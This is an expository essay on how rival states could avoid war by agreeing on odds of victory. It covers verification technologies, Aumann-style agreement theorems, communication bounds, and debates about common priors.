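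When they negotiated the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspectors learned. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also came to think that inspections would embarrass its military more than they would weaken it.

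Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The settings therefore matter, but we cannot infer from three selected cases how often the trade-off has prevented agreements elsewhere.

### Calculating the odds without showing the secrets

The missile sensor had to answer one yes-or-no question about an object in front of it. A more capable, hypothetical device would take in both sides' secrets, work out p and hold a draw at those odds. In the example above, A knows that p is 0.5, so it expects 0.5 from the draw and 0.4 from war. B believes that p is 0.1, so it expects 0.9 from the draw and 0.8 from war. Both would agree to use the device, although no fixed odds suit them both, and A would not have to weaken itself.

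Telling the rivals the odds could give away a secret. In the earlier example of strong and weak armies, a strong A that is told its odds are 0.8 knows that B is weak. The device could avoid this by announcing only the winner.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares several technologies that could do part of this job. It is about inventors who must show an idea to an investor to get funding but fear that the investor will use it without paying. The table applies three of these technologies to a lottery and adds a trusted third party.

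| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Documents, and access for its inspectors | The odds, or only the winner |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each side's data, in pieces that reveal nothing separately | The result of the agreed calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One side's data and a claim about it | Confirmation that the claim is true |
| Trusted hardware | Both sides' data, and programs to act for them | The agreed result, after which the hardware deletes the rest |

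A **trusted third party** is the only one of the four that can inspect an army directly. Coe and Vaynman say that, in principle, a monitor that reports only whether a state is complying removes the trade-off. In practice, both sides must trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies, and the United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the United Nations inspection body in Iraq. Inspectors can count tanks, but they would find it harder to judge morale or detect a secret alliance. They would also need a method for turning their findings into a probability of victory, and the rivals might not accept that method.

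**Secure multi-party computation** lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. Suppose A has 40 ships and B has 25, and they want to know the total. A, B and a neutral party each run a computer. A picks random numbers that add up to 40, say 13, −9 and 36, and sends one to each computer. B does the same with 50, −31 and 6. The computers add the numbers they receive, getting 63, −40 and 42, which sum to 65. (Real systems choose the numbers so that no single one gives any hint of a fleet's size.) Multiplication also works but takes more messages, so the computers could in principle run a complete model of a war.

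If the output is the total number of ships, B can subtract its own 25 and learn that A has 40, so the rivals must choose the output carefully. Stephenson and colleagues also warn that the parties holding the pieces might collude or use their position to demand payment.

The computers cannot check how many ships A has. If A has 40 but enters 80, the result will be wrong even if the calculation is correct. When nobody can check the inputs, the method can replace the confidential mediator described earlier, but it cannot do better than the best mediator, who still left a 10% chance of war in the example of strong and weak armies.

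A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If auditors had counted A's weapons and digitally signed the figures, A could prove that, under an agreed formula, those figures give it at least a 0.4 chance of winning against the forces B has declared. B would still have to trust the auditors, because the proof would show only that the signed figures give that result. The proof also could not account for any forces B was hiding.

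Stephenson and colleagues add that a buyer may not know what to ask. A buyer with proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Similarly, B might accept proof that A has 200 missiles and never ask whether its crews can launch them. Disclosing even a bare fact may also help rivals. If the Manhattan Project had announced that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction, rival programmes could have avoided unproductive lines of research.

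**Trusted hardware.** A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs programs on data while keeping the data secret. In Stephenson and colleagues' scheme, the inventor and the investor each put an AI agent inside one. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain. If both accept a deal, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything. In their model, the inventor reveals the whole idea if the hardware is secure enough for an idea of that value, and reveals nothing without the hardware. An inventor who could realise 40% of the idea's value alone would get 70% by selling it this way.

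For a lottery, the hardware would have to release only the odds or the winner and keep the secrets whatever happened. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware has vulnerabilities, and propose splitting the secret among systems from several providers, so that a set number of providers would have to collude to read it. Suppose three must collude, each breach has a 50% chance of detection, and each provider would lose 10 million if caught. By their formula, secrets worth up to 210 million would then be safe. The formula treats the chances of detection as independent, so it overstates the protection if the systems share a flaw. A plan that could decide who rules a country may be worth far more than that to the rival, who could also attack before anyone investigated the breach.

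Stephenson and colleagues let the investor limit how much its agent can pay, which protects the investor from a faulty agent. A similar limit could defeat the purpose of the lottery. B thinks p is 0.1, so it would tell its agent to allow A odds of at most 0.2. The agent would then reject the correct odds of 0.5. B would have to accept the result without setting a limit, or let its agent revise the limit based on the calculation.

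The scheme is also harder to apply to armies than to inventions. An invention is information, so the investor's agent can examine it directly inside the hardware. The hardware can hold only a description of an army. It can guarantee that it ran the agreed calculation on that description, but not that the description is accurate. Sensors like the one for the missile treaty could supply a few of the inputs, but no sensor can measure a population's willingness to endure a long war.

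All four methods also need a model of battle that both sides accept. Suppose that, given the same inputs, A's model gives A a 0.6 chance of winning and B's model gives A a 0.3 chance. With war costs of 0.1 each, no lottery odds suit both sides, and keeping the inputs secret doesn't change that.

Even arguing about the model could give secrets away. If A has a large hidden submarine fleet, it will want a model that gives submarines a lot of weight, and B may guess why. The rivals could avoid this by agreeing on the model before either built its forces, but then each would have a reason to build whatever the model rewarded, whether or not it would help win a war.

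## How fast honest agents can agree on a probability

The methods in the last section combine both sides' private evidence in one calculation. In a simpler approach, each side keeps its evidence to itself and says only how likely it thinks A is to win. Each then revises its estimate after hearing the other's, and they repeat the exchange. If both are honest, reason perfectly and share a prior, they will eventually agree.

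### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates are equal. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall that when they were students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the paper.

The proof is mostly counting. Suppose there are seven equally likely states of the world and each side holds one intelligence report, which it doesn't show the other.

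| State | A's report | B's report | Who would win a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | A |
| 2 | A1 | B1 | B |
| 3 | A1 | B2 | B |
| 4 | A2 | B2 | A |
| 5 | A2 | B1 | B |
| 6 | A2 | B2 | B |
| 7 | A3 | B3 | A |

Suppose the true state is 1. B holds B1, so it can't rule out state 5. In state 5, A would hold A2 and couldn't rule out states 4 and 6. If we keep asking what each side thinks the other might be thinking, we reach every state from 1 to 6. We never reach state 7, because neither side considers it possible in any of the other six states. A fact is common knowledge in state 1 if it is true in all six of those states.

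A puts its chance of winning at 1/3 whether it holds A1 or A2, so A's estimate is common knowledge, and A wins in two of the six states. If B's estimate of A's chance is also common knowledge, it must be 1/3 too, as the table shows. B's reports divide up the same six states, so a common-knowledge estimate of 1/2 would require A to win in three of them.

The general proof uses probabilities instead of counts. The relevant states divide exactly into groups by A's reports, and also by B's. If A's estimate is the same in every one of A's groups, it equals A's chance of winning across all these states. The same is true of B's estimate, so the two estimates are equal.

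Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that honest agents can agree on a probability even if neither knows what kind of evidence the other is using. Once the rivals' p_A and p_B are common knowledge, the optimism gap is zero, so if war has any positive cost, there is a lottery that both prefer to fighting.

### Exchanging estimates

Two rivals can tell each other their estimates without making them common knowledge in the sense the theorem needs. If A announces 0.75 and B replies with 0.25, both know what A thought before B replied. But B's reply may have changed A's estimate, so B can't yet be sure what A thinks now.

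Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that the two agents will eventually agree if they keep announcing and revising their estimates, as long as each can hold only finitely many different reports. They also found that agreement can take any number of steps, with both agents repeating the same conflicting estimates until the last one.

Their 2023 paper contains an example with six announcements. The table below restates it as a war, with the paper's weights multiplied by 36 to give 3,280 equally likely states. Each entry is the number of states in which the two sides hold that pair of reports.

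| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A wins 27, B wins 9 | – | – | – | – |
| A2 | – | A wins 27 | B wins 9 | – | – |
| A3 | B wins 72 | A wins 216 | – | – | – |
| A4 | – | – | A wins 3 | – | B wins 1 |
| A5 | – | B wins 729 | – | A wins 2,187 | – |

Both sides know this table. Suppose A actually holds A1 and B holds B1. With A1, A wins in 27 states out of 36, so it puts its chance at 3/4. With B1, B knows that A wins in 27 states out of 108, so it puts A's chance at 1/4. They take turns to announce their estimates of A's chance:

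| Announcement | Estimate | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A | 3/4 | Nothing, because every one of A's reports gives 3/4 |
| 2. B | 1/4 | B does not hold B4 or B5, which would have made it certain who wins |
| 3. A | 3/4 | A does not hold A4 or A5, which would now make it certain |
| 4. B | 1/4 | B does not hold B2 or B3, so it must hold B1 |
| 5. A | 3/4 | A does not hold A3, so it must hold A1 |
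| 6. B | 3/4 | Nothing new, and they agree |

If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A needs lottery odds of at least 0.65. For the first four announcements B will allow A at most 0.35, so they appear to be deadlocked. After the fifth, B will allow up to 0.85, though A has not changed its estimate or shown B its report.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that nobody can tell from a transcript whether two sides are being stubborn, though an outsider who read the first four lines would probably conclude that they were. Any finite series of estimates could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people, except that if one of them claims to be certain, the other must agree immediately. Someone who had watched rivals repeat themselves for weeks could therefore not rule out that they were making progress.

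### How many messages it takes

A promise of eventual agreement isn't much use to rivals with armies ready. Aaronson found that honest people need not have an absurdly long conversation to resolve a disagreement. He had begun with the conjecture that the length of such a conversation might explain why they disagree.

He asks for slightly less than exact agreement. Under the two sides' shared prior, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε must be at most δ. He proves that they reach this point after at most 1/(δε²) messages if they just take turns announcing their current estimates. The bound doesn't depend on how much each side knows.

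The proof uses the average of the square of each side's estimate. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.5, and is about to read a report that will change this to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average estimate will still be 0.5, because nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction. But the average square will rise from 0.25 to (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. The increase of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the distance the estimate moves.

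In general, a better-informed estimate has a higher average square, and the difference equals the average squared distance between the two estimates. When A announces its estimate, B knows that number as well as its own report, so B's estimate is better informed. If the two are still more than ε apart with probability δ or more, B's average square exceeds A's by more than δε². If they are still that far apart after B replies, A's new average square exceeds B's by more than δε². An estimate between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1, so these increases can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

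The same argument gives a limit four times lower. If A's chance of winning under the prior is m, the average square starts at m² or more. It can't exceed m, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it bigger. Since m − m² is at most 1/4, 1/(4δε²) messages are enough.

These agents are very unlike people in an argument. Aaronson imagines Alice putting the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90% and Bob putting it at 5%. If Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90% on average, perhaps a little more or less depending on what else he knows, which few people expect when they enter an argument. Aaronson also says the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour and, with probability 3/4, agree within 1/4 about the risk of a large rise in sea level. His bound for agents to reach that level of agreement is 64 messages.

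### Costly wars need less talk

Rivals don't need to agree exactly. Some lottery suits both as soon as p_A − p_B is no more than c_A + c_B, so they can set ε equal to their combined war costs. (Strictly they need less than this, since a gap in the other direction, with both sides pessimistic, does no harm.)

Suppose war would cost each side 0.15, so ε is 0.3, and the rivals will accept a 5% chance of still being too far apart, so δ is 0.05. Aaronson's bound is 1/(0.05 × 0.09), or about 222 messages, and the tighter version gives about 56. In the six-announcement example, the probability of being more than 0.3 apart is 33% after the first announcement, 11% after the second and 3.6% after the third, so three messages are enough. The long deadlock is one of the rare cases that δ allows for.

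Halving the war costs quadruples the bound. If the shrine in the earlier example becomes four times as valuable to both sides, the combined costs fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the bound for the same δ rises from 125 messages to 2,000.

These figures assume that each side sends its exact estimate, which could be a very long number. Aaronson gives two ways to shorten the messages:

- **Rounded numbers.** Each side rounds its estimate and adds a little random noise. With ε at 0.3, a message can be as short as 11 bits, or binary digits.
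- **High, low or medium.** Each side says how its estimate compares with that of an imaginary outsider who shares the prior and has heard the whole conversation but has no secrets. "High" means above the outsider's estimate by more than ε/4, which is 0.075 here. Each message takes 2 bits.

People often describe all these bounds as "on the order of 1/(δε²)", which leaves out a constant. The constant makes a large difference:

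| Combined war costs (ε) | Exact numbers: 1/(δε²) | Rounded numbers: 2/(δε²) | High, low or medium: 3,072/(δε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,144,000 |
| 0.3 | 222 | 444 | 682,667 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 160 | 245,760 |

*Upper bounds on the number of messages, with δ = 0.05.*

At ε = 0.3, the rounded version needs at most about 4,900 bits in total, less than a page of text. The bound for the two-bit version is far higher, but Aaronson says he did not try to improve its constant, so the number of messages actually needed is probably much lower.

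The bounds are worst cases, but Aaronson shows that some conversations come close to them when ε is small. In his example, each side holds a string of plus and minus signs, and the meaning of each sign depends on one the other side holds. Revealing A's first sign settles one disagreement but creates another about B's first sign, and this continues down both strings. The rivals' probabilities stay the same distance apart until they have exchanged every sign.

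For this example he finds a better method that takes only two messages. Each side sends a batch of its early signs at once, with each sign slightly more likely to be random than the one before. Because the signs gradually become less informative, the conversation never stops with a large piece of news half explained. The added noise therefore helps the rivals agree.

The 5% failure rate is calculated from the shared prior, so it is only as accurate as that prior. If both sides think some state of the world is almost impossible and it turns out to be the true one, the theorem puts no limit on how long they might disagree.

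### What each side has to calculate

The number of messages doesn't measure how much computation the agents do between them. If the relevant facts take 10,000 bits to describe, there are 2^10,000 possible states, and a perfect reasoner has to weigh all of them after every message.

Aaronson assumes that each side can say how likely A is to win in any fully specified state and can draw random examples of the states that either side would consider possible. A staff could then estimate A's overall chance by drawing many examples and averaging A's chance across them, much as it might run a war game repeatedly.

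Such an estimate is only approximate, which is a problem when messages depend on sharp thresholds. If A must say "high" above 0.6 and "medium" below it, and its true estimate is almost exactly 0.6, a tiny error can change the message. The random noise in the rounded version hides these small errors. Aaronson proves that the two sides can then imitate perfect reasoners so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knew the true state and read the whole conversation, could hardly tell the difference.

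The number of steps required doesn't grow with the amount each side knows, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, that expression is about 11 million, so the number of steps could have millions of digits. Aaronson says the procedure isn't practical, though he expects others can improve it a great deal.

He also discusses an earlier result by the economist Robin Hanson about reasoners with limited computing power. Under certain assumptions, if two of them knowingly disagree about a fact, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem. The result suggests that two staffs who share all their data and still disagree about who would win would do better to look for the step where their calculations differ than to collect more intelligence.

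### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

Few generals reason like Aaronson's agents, even approximately. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proves the same bound under a much weaker requirement, based on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that rain falls on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

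The main example is a doctor and a computer model that discuss one patient a day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see things that are not in the data. They take turns stating a probability until their numbers are within ε of each other, and then they find out the patient's outcome.

Collina and colleagues require each party to be calibrated in a slightly stronger sense. On the days when, at a given point in the conversation, the doctor had just said 40% and the model then said 60%, the outcome should have occurred 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the doctor's replies to the model. Neither party has to take the whole conversation into account, as a perfect reasoner would, and they don't need a common prior.

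If both meet this condition over enough days, their estimates come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. Their final estimates are also more accurate than either party's first one, and longer conversations bring greater improvement. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model meet the condition, whoever its partner is. Perfect reasoners with a correct prior meet the condition automatically, so Aaronson's result follows as a special case.

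They also study conversations in which the parties name the action they think best instead of giving probabilities. These conversations take at most 1/(δε) rounds, or 67 in our example instead of 222, where ε now measures how much worse one party thinks the other's proposed action is than its own. But both parties judge the actions by the doctor's goals. Rivals for a throne have no such shared goal, so they can't expect to converge by recommending lotteries to each other.

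A more basic problem is that calibration needs a record. The doctor and the model learn how each patient fared, but two princes may quarrel over a throne only once. Even rivals who quarrel often would struggle to build a record, because when a lottery prevents a war, nobody finds out who would have won it. The wars that do happen are a biased sample, since they come from disputes where the rivals could not agree. Exercises and war games could supply more data, but the estimates would then match how often A wins exercises, which may differ from how often A would win wars.

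### When messages go astray

Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and a lost messenger can prevent it. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (June 2026), Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian worked out how far apart the rivals' estimates can be when they only nearly have common knowledge.

The definition allows for two kinds of error. Suppose the rivals believe they are in a situation where A's estimate is one particular number and B's is another. Each side has some sign of whether it is in that situation, and the sign is wrong in cases that total at most 2% of the situation's probability. The estimates match the rivals' beliefs in all but 1% of the situation. By the theorem, the two estimates can then differ by at most 0.06, which is twice the sum of these errors.

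The theorem also covers rivals who reveal only a range for their estimates, with the widths of the ranges added to the limit. If A and B each give a range 0.1 wide and the errors are as above, their estimates can differ by at most 0.26. That is within the combined war costs of 0.3, so some lottery suits both. If the ranges are exactly common knowledge between honest rivals with a common prior, they must overlap. For example, it could not be common knowledge between them that A's estimate is between 0.6 and 0.7 and B's is between 0.3 and 0.4.

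For real negotiators, who work with vague numbers and unreliable channels, this is more encouraging than Aumann's original theorem, but it still assumes a common prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) weakens that assumption too, requiring only that the two agents would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. The next section deals with rivals who would not.

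### Agreeing without being right

Two rivals can agree on a probability that both would reject if they pooled what they know. Suppose A has tossed a coin to decide whether to attack through the north pass or the south pass, and B has tossed a coin to decide which one to guard. Neither can change its plan. B wins if it guards the pass A attacks, and A wins otherwise.

A and B each toss a coin to choose one of two passes, A to use and B to guard. A doesn't know which pass B is guarding, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B also says 1/2. Each would have given the same answer however its own coin had landed, so neither learns anything from the other's answer. They can keep saying 1/2 forever, and it is common knowledge that they agree. But if they told each other which passes they had chosen, both would immediately know who would win.

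This matters less for a lottery than one might expect. With war costs of 0.15 each, both sides accept any odds from 0.35 to 0.65, and a fair coin toss prevents the war. Over many disputes like this one, A would get the prize half the time, whether by lottery or by war. Pooling the information would change who gets the prize in a particular dispute, but the two sides' chances would still add up to one, so they would be no better off in total.

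The agreement is fragile, though. If A learned before the draw that its pass was unguarded, it would refuse any odds below 0.85. If it learned this after losing the draw, it would be giving up a war worth 0.85 and getting nothing in return. We have assumed the loser accepts the result, but real claimants might find this hard. The rivals should hold the draw soon after they agree and be wary of any intelligence that arrives in the meantime.

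Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that cases like this are rare. If the probabilities are picked at random, then with probability 1 a single step of their process brings both sides to the estimate they would have reached by sharing everything. The example of the two passes shows why. Suppose A had chosen north with probability 0.6 and B had guarded north with probability 0.7. A then puts its chance of success at 0.3 if it is going north and 0.7 if it is going south. As soon as A states its estimate, B knows which pass A will use.

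When every report leads to a different estimate, sharing honest estimates improves accuracy but also reveals the reports to anyone who knows how the two are related. If B still had time to move its army, A would lose as much by stating its chance of winning as by handing over its plan. Rounding the estimates reveals less, but it can bring back the problem of agreeing on the wrong number. If B had guarded north with probability 0.51, A's estimate would be 0.49 or 0.51, and a negotiator would round either to "about even".

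In some disputes, honest rivals can't settle on a shared probability before they reach the truth. Lehrer and Samet (2003), in *Agreeing to Agree*, ask when two people with a common prior can have common knowledge that their estimates of an event's probability match. They find that this requires a finite set of situations in which it is common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event is true, and that their ignorance must remain common knowledge once the set itself becomes common knowledge. The condition fails for the example in their subtitle, the odds that "your firm is more profitable than mine".

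The same reasoning applies to armies if the larger one always wins, no two are the same size and each side knows the size of its own. Suppose the rivals have finished talking and their estimates are common knowledge. One of the situations they still consider possible contains the largest army found in any of them, and the side with that army would be certain of winning. That side's estimate must be the same in every remaining situation, so it is certain of winning in all of them. Honest talk therefore ends with both sides knowing who would win, and the weaker side can hope only for the small chance at the prize that the stronger would concede to avoid the losses of fighting.

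The gap between agreement and accuracy is a bigger problem when people have to make a decision together. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study two agents with different information who share the same reward, like a doctor and a diagnostic system choosing a treatment. They construct problems in which the agents immediately agree on which action is best but do badly. In a problem that 10 bits of well-chosen communication would solve, such agents might score 1/32 out of a maximum of 1. They report that earlier work showed agreement does guarantee accuracy under extra conditions, one of which is that each side's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The example of the two passes doesn't meet this condition, because each piece of information is worth nothing without the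 other.

Agents who keep talking until their choice will never change again do somewhat better, but Bedaywi and colleagues show that this can take longer than telling each other everything. They instead design the conversation for the problem. Each agent sorts its possible observations into a small number of groups and reports only which groups its actual observation belongs to. If some short conversation would lead to a good decision, their algorithm finds, in a reasonable time, a conversation that leads to a decision nearly as good. That conversation can be exponentially longer than the shortest one, but its length doesn't depend on how many observations are possible.

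Rivals who wanted an accurate p could use such a method, for example by appointing a joint commission with no stake in the result. They could not run it themselves in the same way, because once they have decided not to fight, one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Why rivals break the rules

All these results assume that both sides report their estimates honestly. Aaronson lists a lack of candour, and a lack of trust in other people's candour, among the reasons Aumann's theorem might not apply to people.

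Honest agents agree quickly because each treats the other's estimate as a summary of real evidence. When Alice tells Bob 90%, she can expect him to move to about 90%. If B trusted A's estimates in the same way, A would gain by exaggerating them, so B has as much reason to doubt them as any other claim A makes about its strength.

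## When the two sides start from different priors

Rivals who start from different priors can disagree about who would win even if they trust each other completely, exchange honest estimates, and show each other every document they have.

### Two theories of battle

Suppose A has better artillery and B has more men. Neither side has any secrets from the other, but they disagree about whether firepower or numbers decide battles. A would win with probability 0.87 if firepower does and 0.16 if numbers do. A is 90% confident in the firepower theory, so it puts its own chance at 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 0.8. B is only 20% confident in that theory, so it puts A's chance at about 0.3.

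If war costs each side 0.15, A needs at least a 0.65 chance of winning the lottery and B will allow A at most 0.45, so no fixed odds are acceptable to both.

In the earlier example of strong and weak armies, the two sides could have ended their disagreement by inspecting each other's troops. Here they would learn nothing new from an inspection. Exchanging estimates doesn't help either, because when A announces 0.8, B learns only that A believes in firepower, which B already knew. A sealed calculation would also fail, because there is no model of battle that both sides accept.

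New facts can even push the two sides further apart. Suppose A openly replaces some of its infantry with more guns. A's chance of winning rises to 0.95 under the firepower theory and falls to 0.05 under the numbers theory. A now puts its chance at 0.86 and B puts it at 0.23, so the optimism gap grows from 0.5 to 0.63.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, describe what may be a real case of this. In 2018 Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, the US Supreme Court nominee she had accused, both testified before a Senate committee. Beforehand, 32% of the public believed her, 26% believed him and 42% were unsure. A few days later the figures were 45%, 33% and 22%, and about three-quarters of each party's supporters believed the witness their party favoured. In models by Freeborn, fully rational people can move apart in this way, even if they agree on how reliable the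 evidence is. The polls don't show that the viewers were rational.

### Whether rational people can have different priors

Many economists think that rational rivals could not start from different priors. They call this view the common prior assumption, or the Harsanyi doctrine, after Harsanyi's argument, which Fearon relied on. On this view, if A's generals believe in firepower and B's don't, A's generals must have read or lived through something that B's haven't, and B's generals would believe in it too if they had.

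Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat probabilities differently from tastes. In the standard theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a person's choices reveal both how much she wants each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Economists accept that people can have different tastes, and Morris sees no obvious reason why they shouldn't also start with different probabilities.

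One reason to treat probabilities differently from tastes is that events can prove a probability badly wrong. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, the economist Muhamet Yildiz (2010) accepts that we may question a belief that contradicts overwhelming evidence. But he points out that bargaining usually depends on a single event, for which there is no long record. For example, the Israeli and Palestinian leaders Ehud Barak and Yasser Arafat could have known the same facts and still disagreed about how a terrorist attack would change American opinion on the Middle East.

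Yildiz doubts that shared experience will remove such differences between real negotiators. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who agree about what is possible, and who watch the same endless stream of evidence, will end up making the same forecasts. But the proof needs an unlimited series of comparable trials, and people disagree about which cases are comparable. A plaintiff may have excellent statistics on how often a judge sides with defendants and still think her own case is special. Generals likewise treat their own war as different from past ones. Yildiz also cites his work with Daron Acemoglu and Victor Chernozhukov, which shows that a slight change in what the two people initially believe about the meaning of the evidence can keep their opinions apart forever.

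Nyarko (2010) offers a more abstract objection. He proves that, of all the beliefs players might hold about each other, those consistent with a common prior are a vanishingly small part, a set of measure zero. This shows that the assumption is demanding, but not that it is wrong, since nobody claims that rational people pick their beliefs at random. A set of measure zero can also contain every case that occurs. For example, the number of ships in a fleet is always a whole number, although whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers.

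Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors by asking each side where it thinks its prior came from. Suppose each general staff learned its theory of battle at its own military academy, and both accept that each academy was just as likely to teach the other's theory as its own, whatever really decides battles. Hanson's argument implies that they cannot consistently go on disagreeing.

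To show this, he imagines what A would have believed before it knew which prior it would get, and calls this A's pre-prior. He then requires A's prior to match what A would get by updating its pre-prior on which priors the two sides received, a condition he calls pre-rationality. Suppose A received the prior that gives it a 0.8 chance of winning and B received the one that gives A a 0.3 chance. Once updated on this, A's pre-prior must give A a 0.8 chance. If the two priors had been swapped, it would have to give A a 0.3 chance. So A has to believe that its academy would have taught it to be gloomy only if gloom was justified, and that what B's academy taught was linked to the truth only insofar as B's prior varied along with A's.

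People rarely have grounds for believing this about themselves. Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to genes for optimism and pessimism, neither has reason to trust their own prior over the other's, because people are no more likely to inherit a gene for believing in a small universe when the universe is small. A's generals might reply that their academy had checked its theory against more wars, but Hanson would count that as a difference in information rather than in priors, because it is evidence they could show to B.

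The weak point of Hanson's argument is the pre-rationality condition. Hanson mentions a person who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that experimenters altered her brain to make her believe it. Someone who escaped the experiment might say that if it had been done to her, she would have wrongly believed that fleas sing. This sounds sensible, but it breaks the condition, which requires her to say that fleas probably would sing in that case. The argument is therefore strongest between rivals who regard each other as equally sane and equally well taught. A side that thinks the enemy's academy teaches nonsense can keep its prior, though it ought to be able to explain why its own academy doesn't.

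### Smith and Stam against Fey and Ramsay

Political scientists have had the same argument about war. In a 2004 article, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modelled two nations that bargain with different priors about which would win a fight to the finish. They treat the priors as different ideas of how the world works, and the disagreement as a basic cause of war.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that a model with a common prior can represent different ideas of how the world works. Their example has six equally likely situations, and A would win a war only in situations 1 and 2. The real situation is 2. Both sides have seen what a new weapon does in another country's war, which rules out situations 3 and 4. A's training and history let it narrow the possibilities to 2 and 6, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B, with a different background, can narrow them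 only to 2, 5 and 6, so it puts A's chance at 1/3.

Now both learn that situation 6 is false. A becomes certain that it would win, while B's estimate of A's chance rises only to 1/2. The gap between their estimates has tripled, from 1/6 to 1/2, although they started from the same prior and reasoned correctly. Fey and Ramsay give another example in which the two sides agree at first and then disagree after learning the same fact.

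What Fey and Ramsay call a theory or world view is therefore a kind of private information. If A and B explained to each other which situations they could rule out, and why, they would agree that A would win. A side that believes in firepower and a side that believes in numbers would still disagree however long they talked.

Fey and Ramsay doubt that disagreements like the one about firepower make sense between rational states. They ask where different priors could come from, if not from education, culture or experience. They think that a theorist who explains a war by different priors has hardly explained it, and compare such an explanation to the claim that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) reject the charge that their departure from the usual assumption of a common prior was unnecessary.

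Fey and Ramsay are right that different priors are too easy an explanation if nobody says where they came from. But their question doesn't show that everything people absorb from their education is evidence that they could pass on. It may also be hard to tell from outside which kind of disagreement two rivals have. As long as they agree about which situations are possible, a theorist can always build a model with a common prior that reproduces their beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on for any finite number of steps. The practical check is to have them share everything they know. Any gap that remains comes from their priors or from mistakes in reasoning. (Aumann himself suggested that such mistakes might explain why people disagree.)

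Dropping the common prior doesn't mean that "anything can happen", as *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* puts it. Each side's beliefs must still be internally consistent, so A cannot expect the next piece of evidence to raise its own estimate on average, but it can expect that evidence to raise B's.

### Waiting for the other side to see sense

If A is confident that firepower decides battles, it should also be confident that events will prove it right and change B's mind. B expects events to change A's mind instead. Yildiz (2004) shows in *Waiting to Persuade* that these expectations can delay a settlement for a long time, even though both sides know the delay is wasteful.

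In Yildiz's model, two people are dividing a dollar. In each round, chance decides which of them makes an offer. If the other refuses, the dollar loses a little of its value and they move to the next round. The chance to make offers is the only source of bargaining power, and Yildiz uses it to represent things like the sympathy of a powerful mediator. Each person expects to make more of the offers than the other thinks likely. Both revise their expectations as they see who gets to make the offers.

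Suppose A thinks it will make 80% of the offers, and B thinks A will make 30%. Each holds its view about as firmly as if it had already watched ten rounds, and the dollar loses 1% of its value each round. By Yildiz's formulas, they will settle after 6 to 11 rounds and lose 6% to 10% of the dollar by waiting. The settlement date doesn't depend on who makes the offers, and both sides can work it out at the start. They can't settle earlier because the terms on that date will depend on who has made the offers by then, and each side expects to have made most of them.

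The two sides settle while their estimates of who would win are still 0.24 to 0.31 apart. It would take about 485 rounds for that gap to become too small to matter. They settle sooner because the first few rounds can change a side's estimate a good deal, but each later round changes it less, and eventually the hope of persuading the other side isn't worth losing another 1% of the prize. With other numbers, they can lose up to about 17% of the prize by waiting.

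Yildiz proves that two optimistic sides agree immediately if neither will change its mind for long enough. When both expect a great deal from the future, there are few divisions that both prefer to waiting. A stronger bargaining position would therefore gain either side little, so it isn't worth holding out for one.

This is less reassuring for rivals with armies, because a side that rejects an offer in Yildiz's model can only keep negotiating, while a claimant who expects to win a war can fight one. For disputes that end in a verdict, such as lawsuits, Yildiz uses the same condition as for lotteries, with legal costs in place of war costs.

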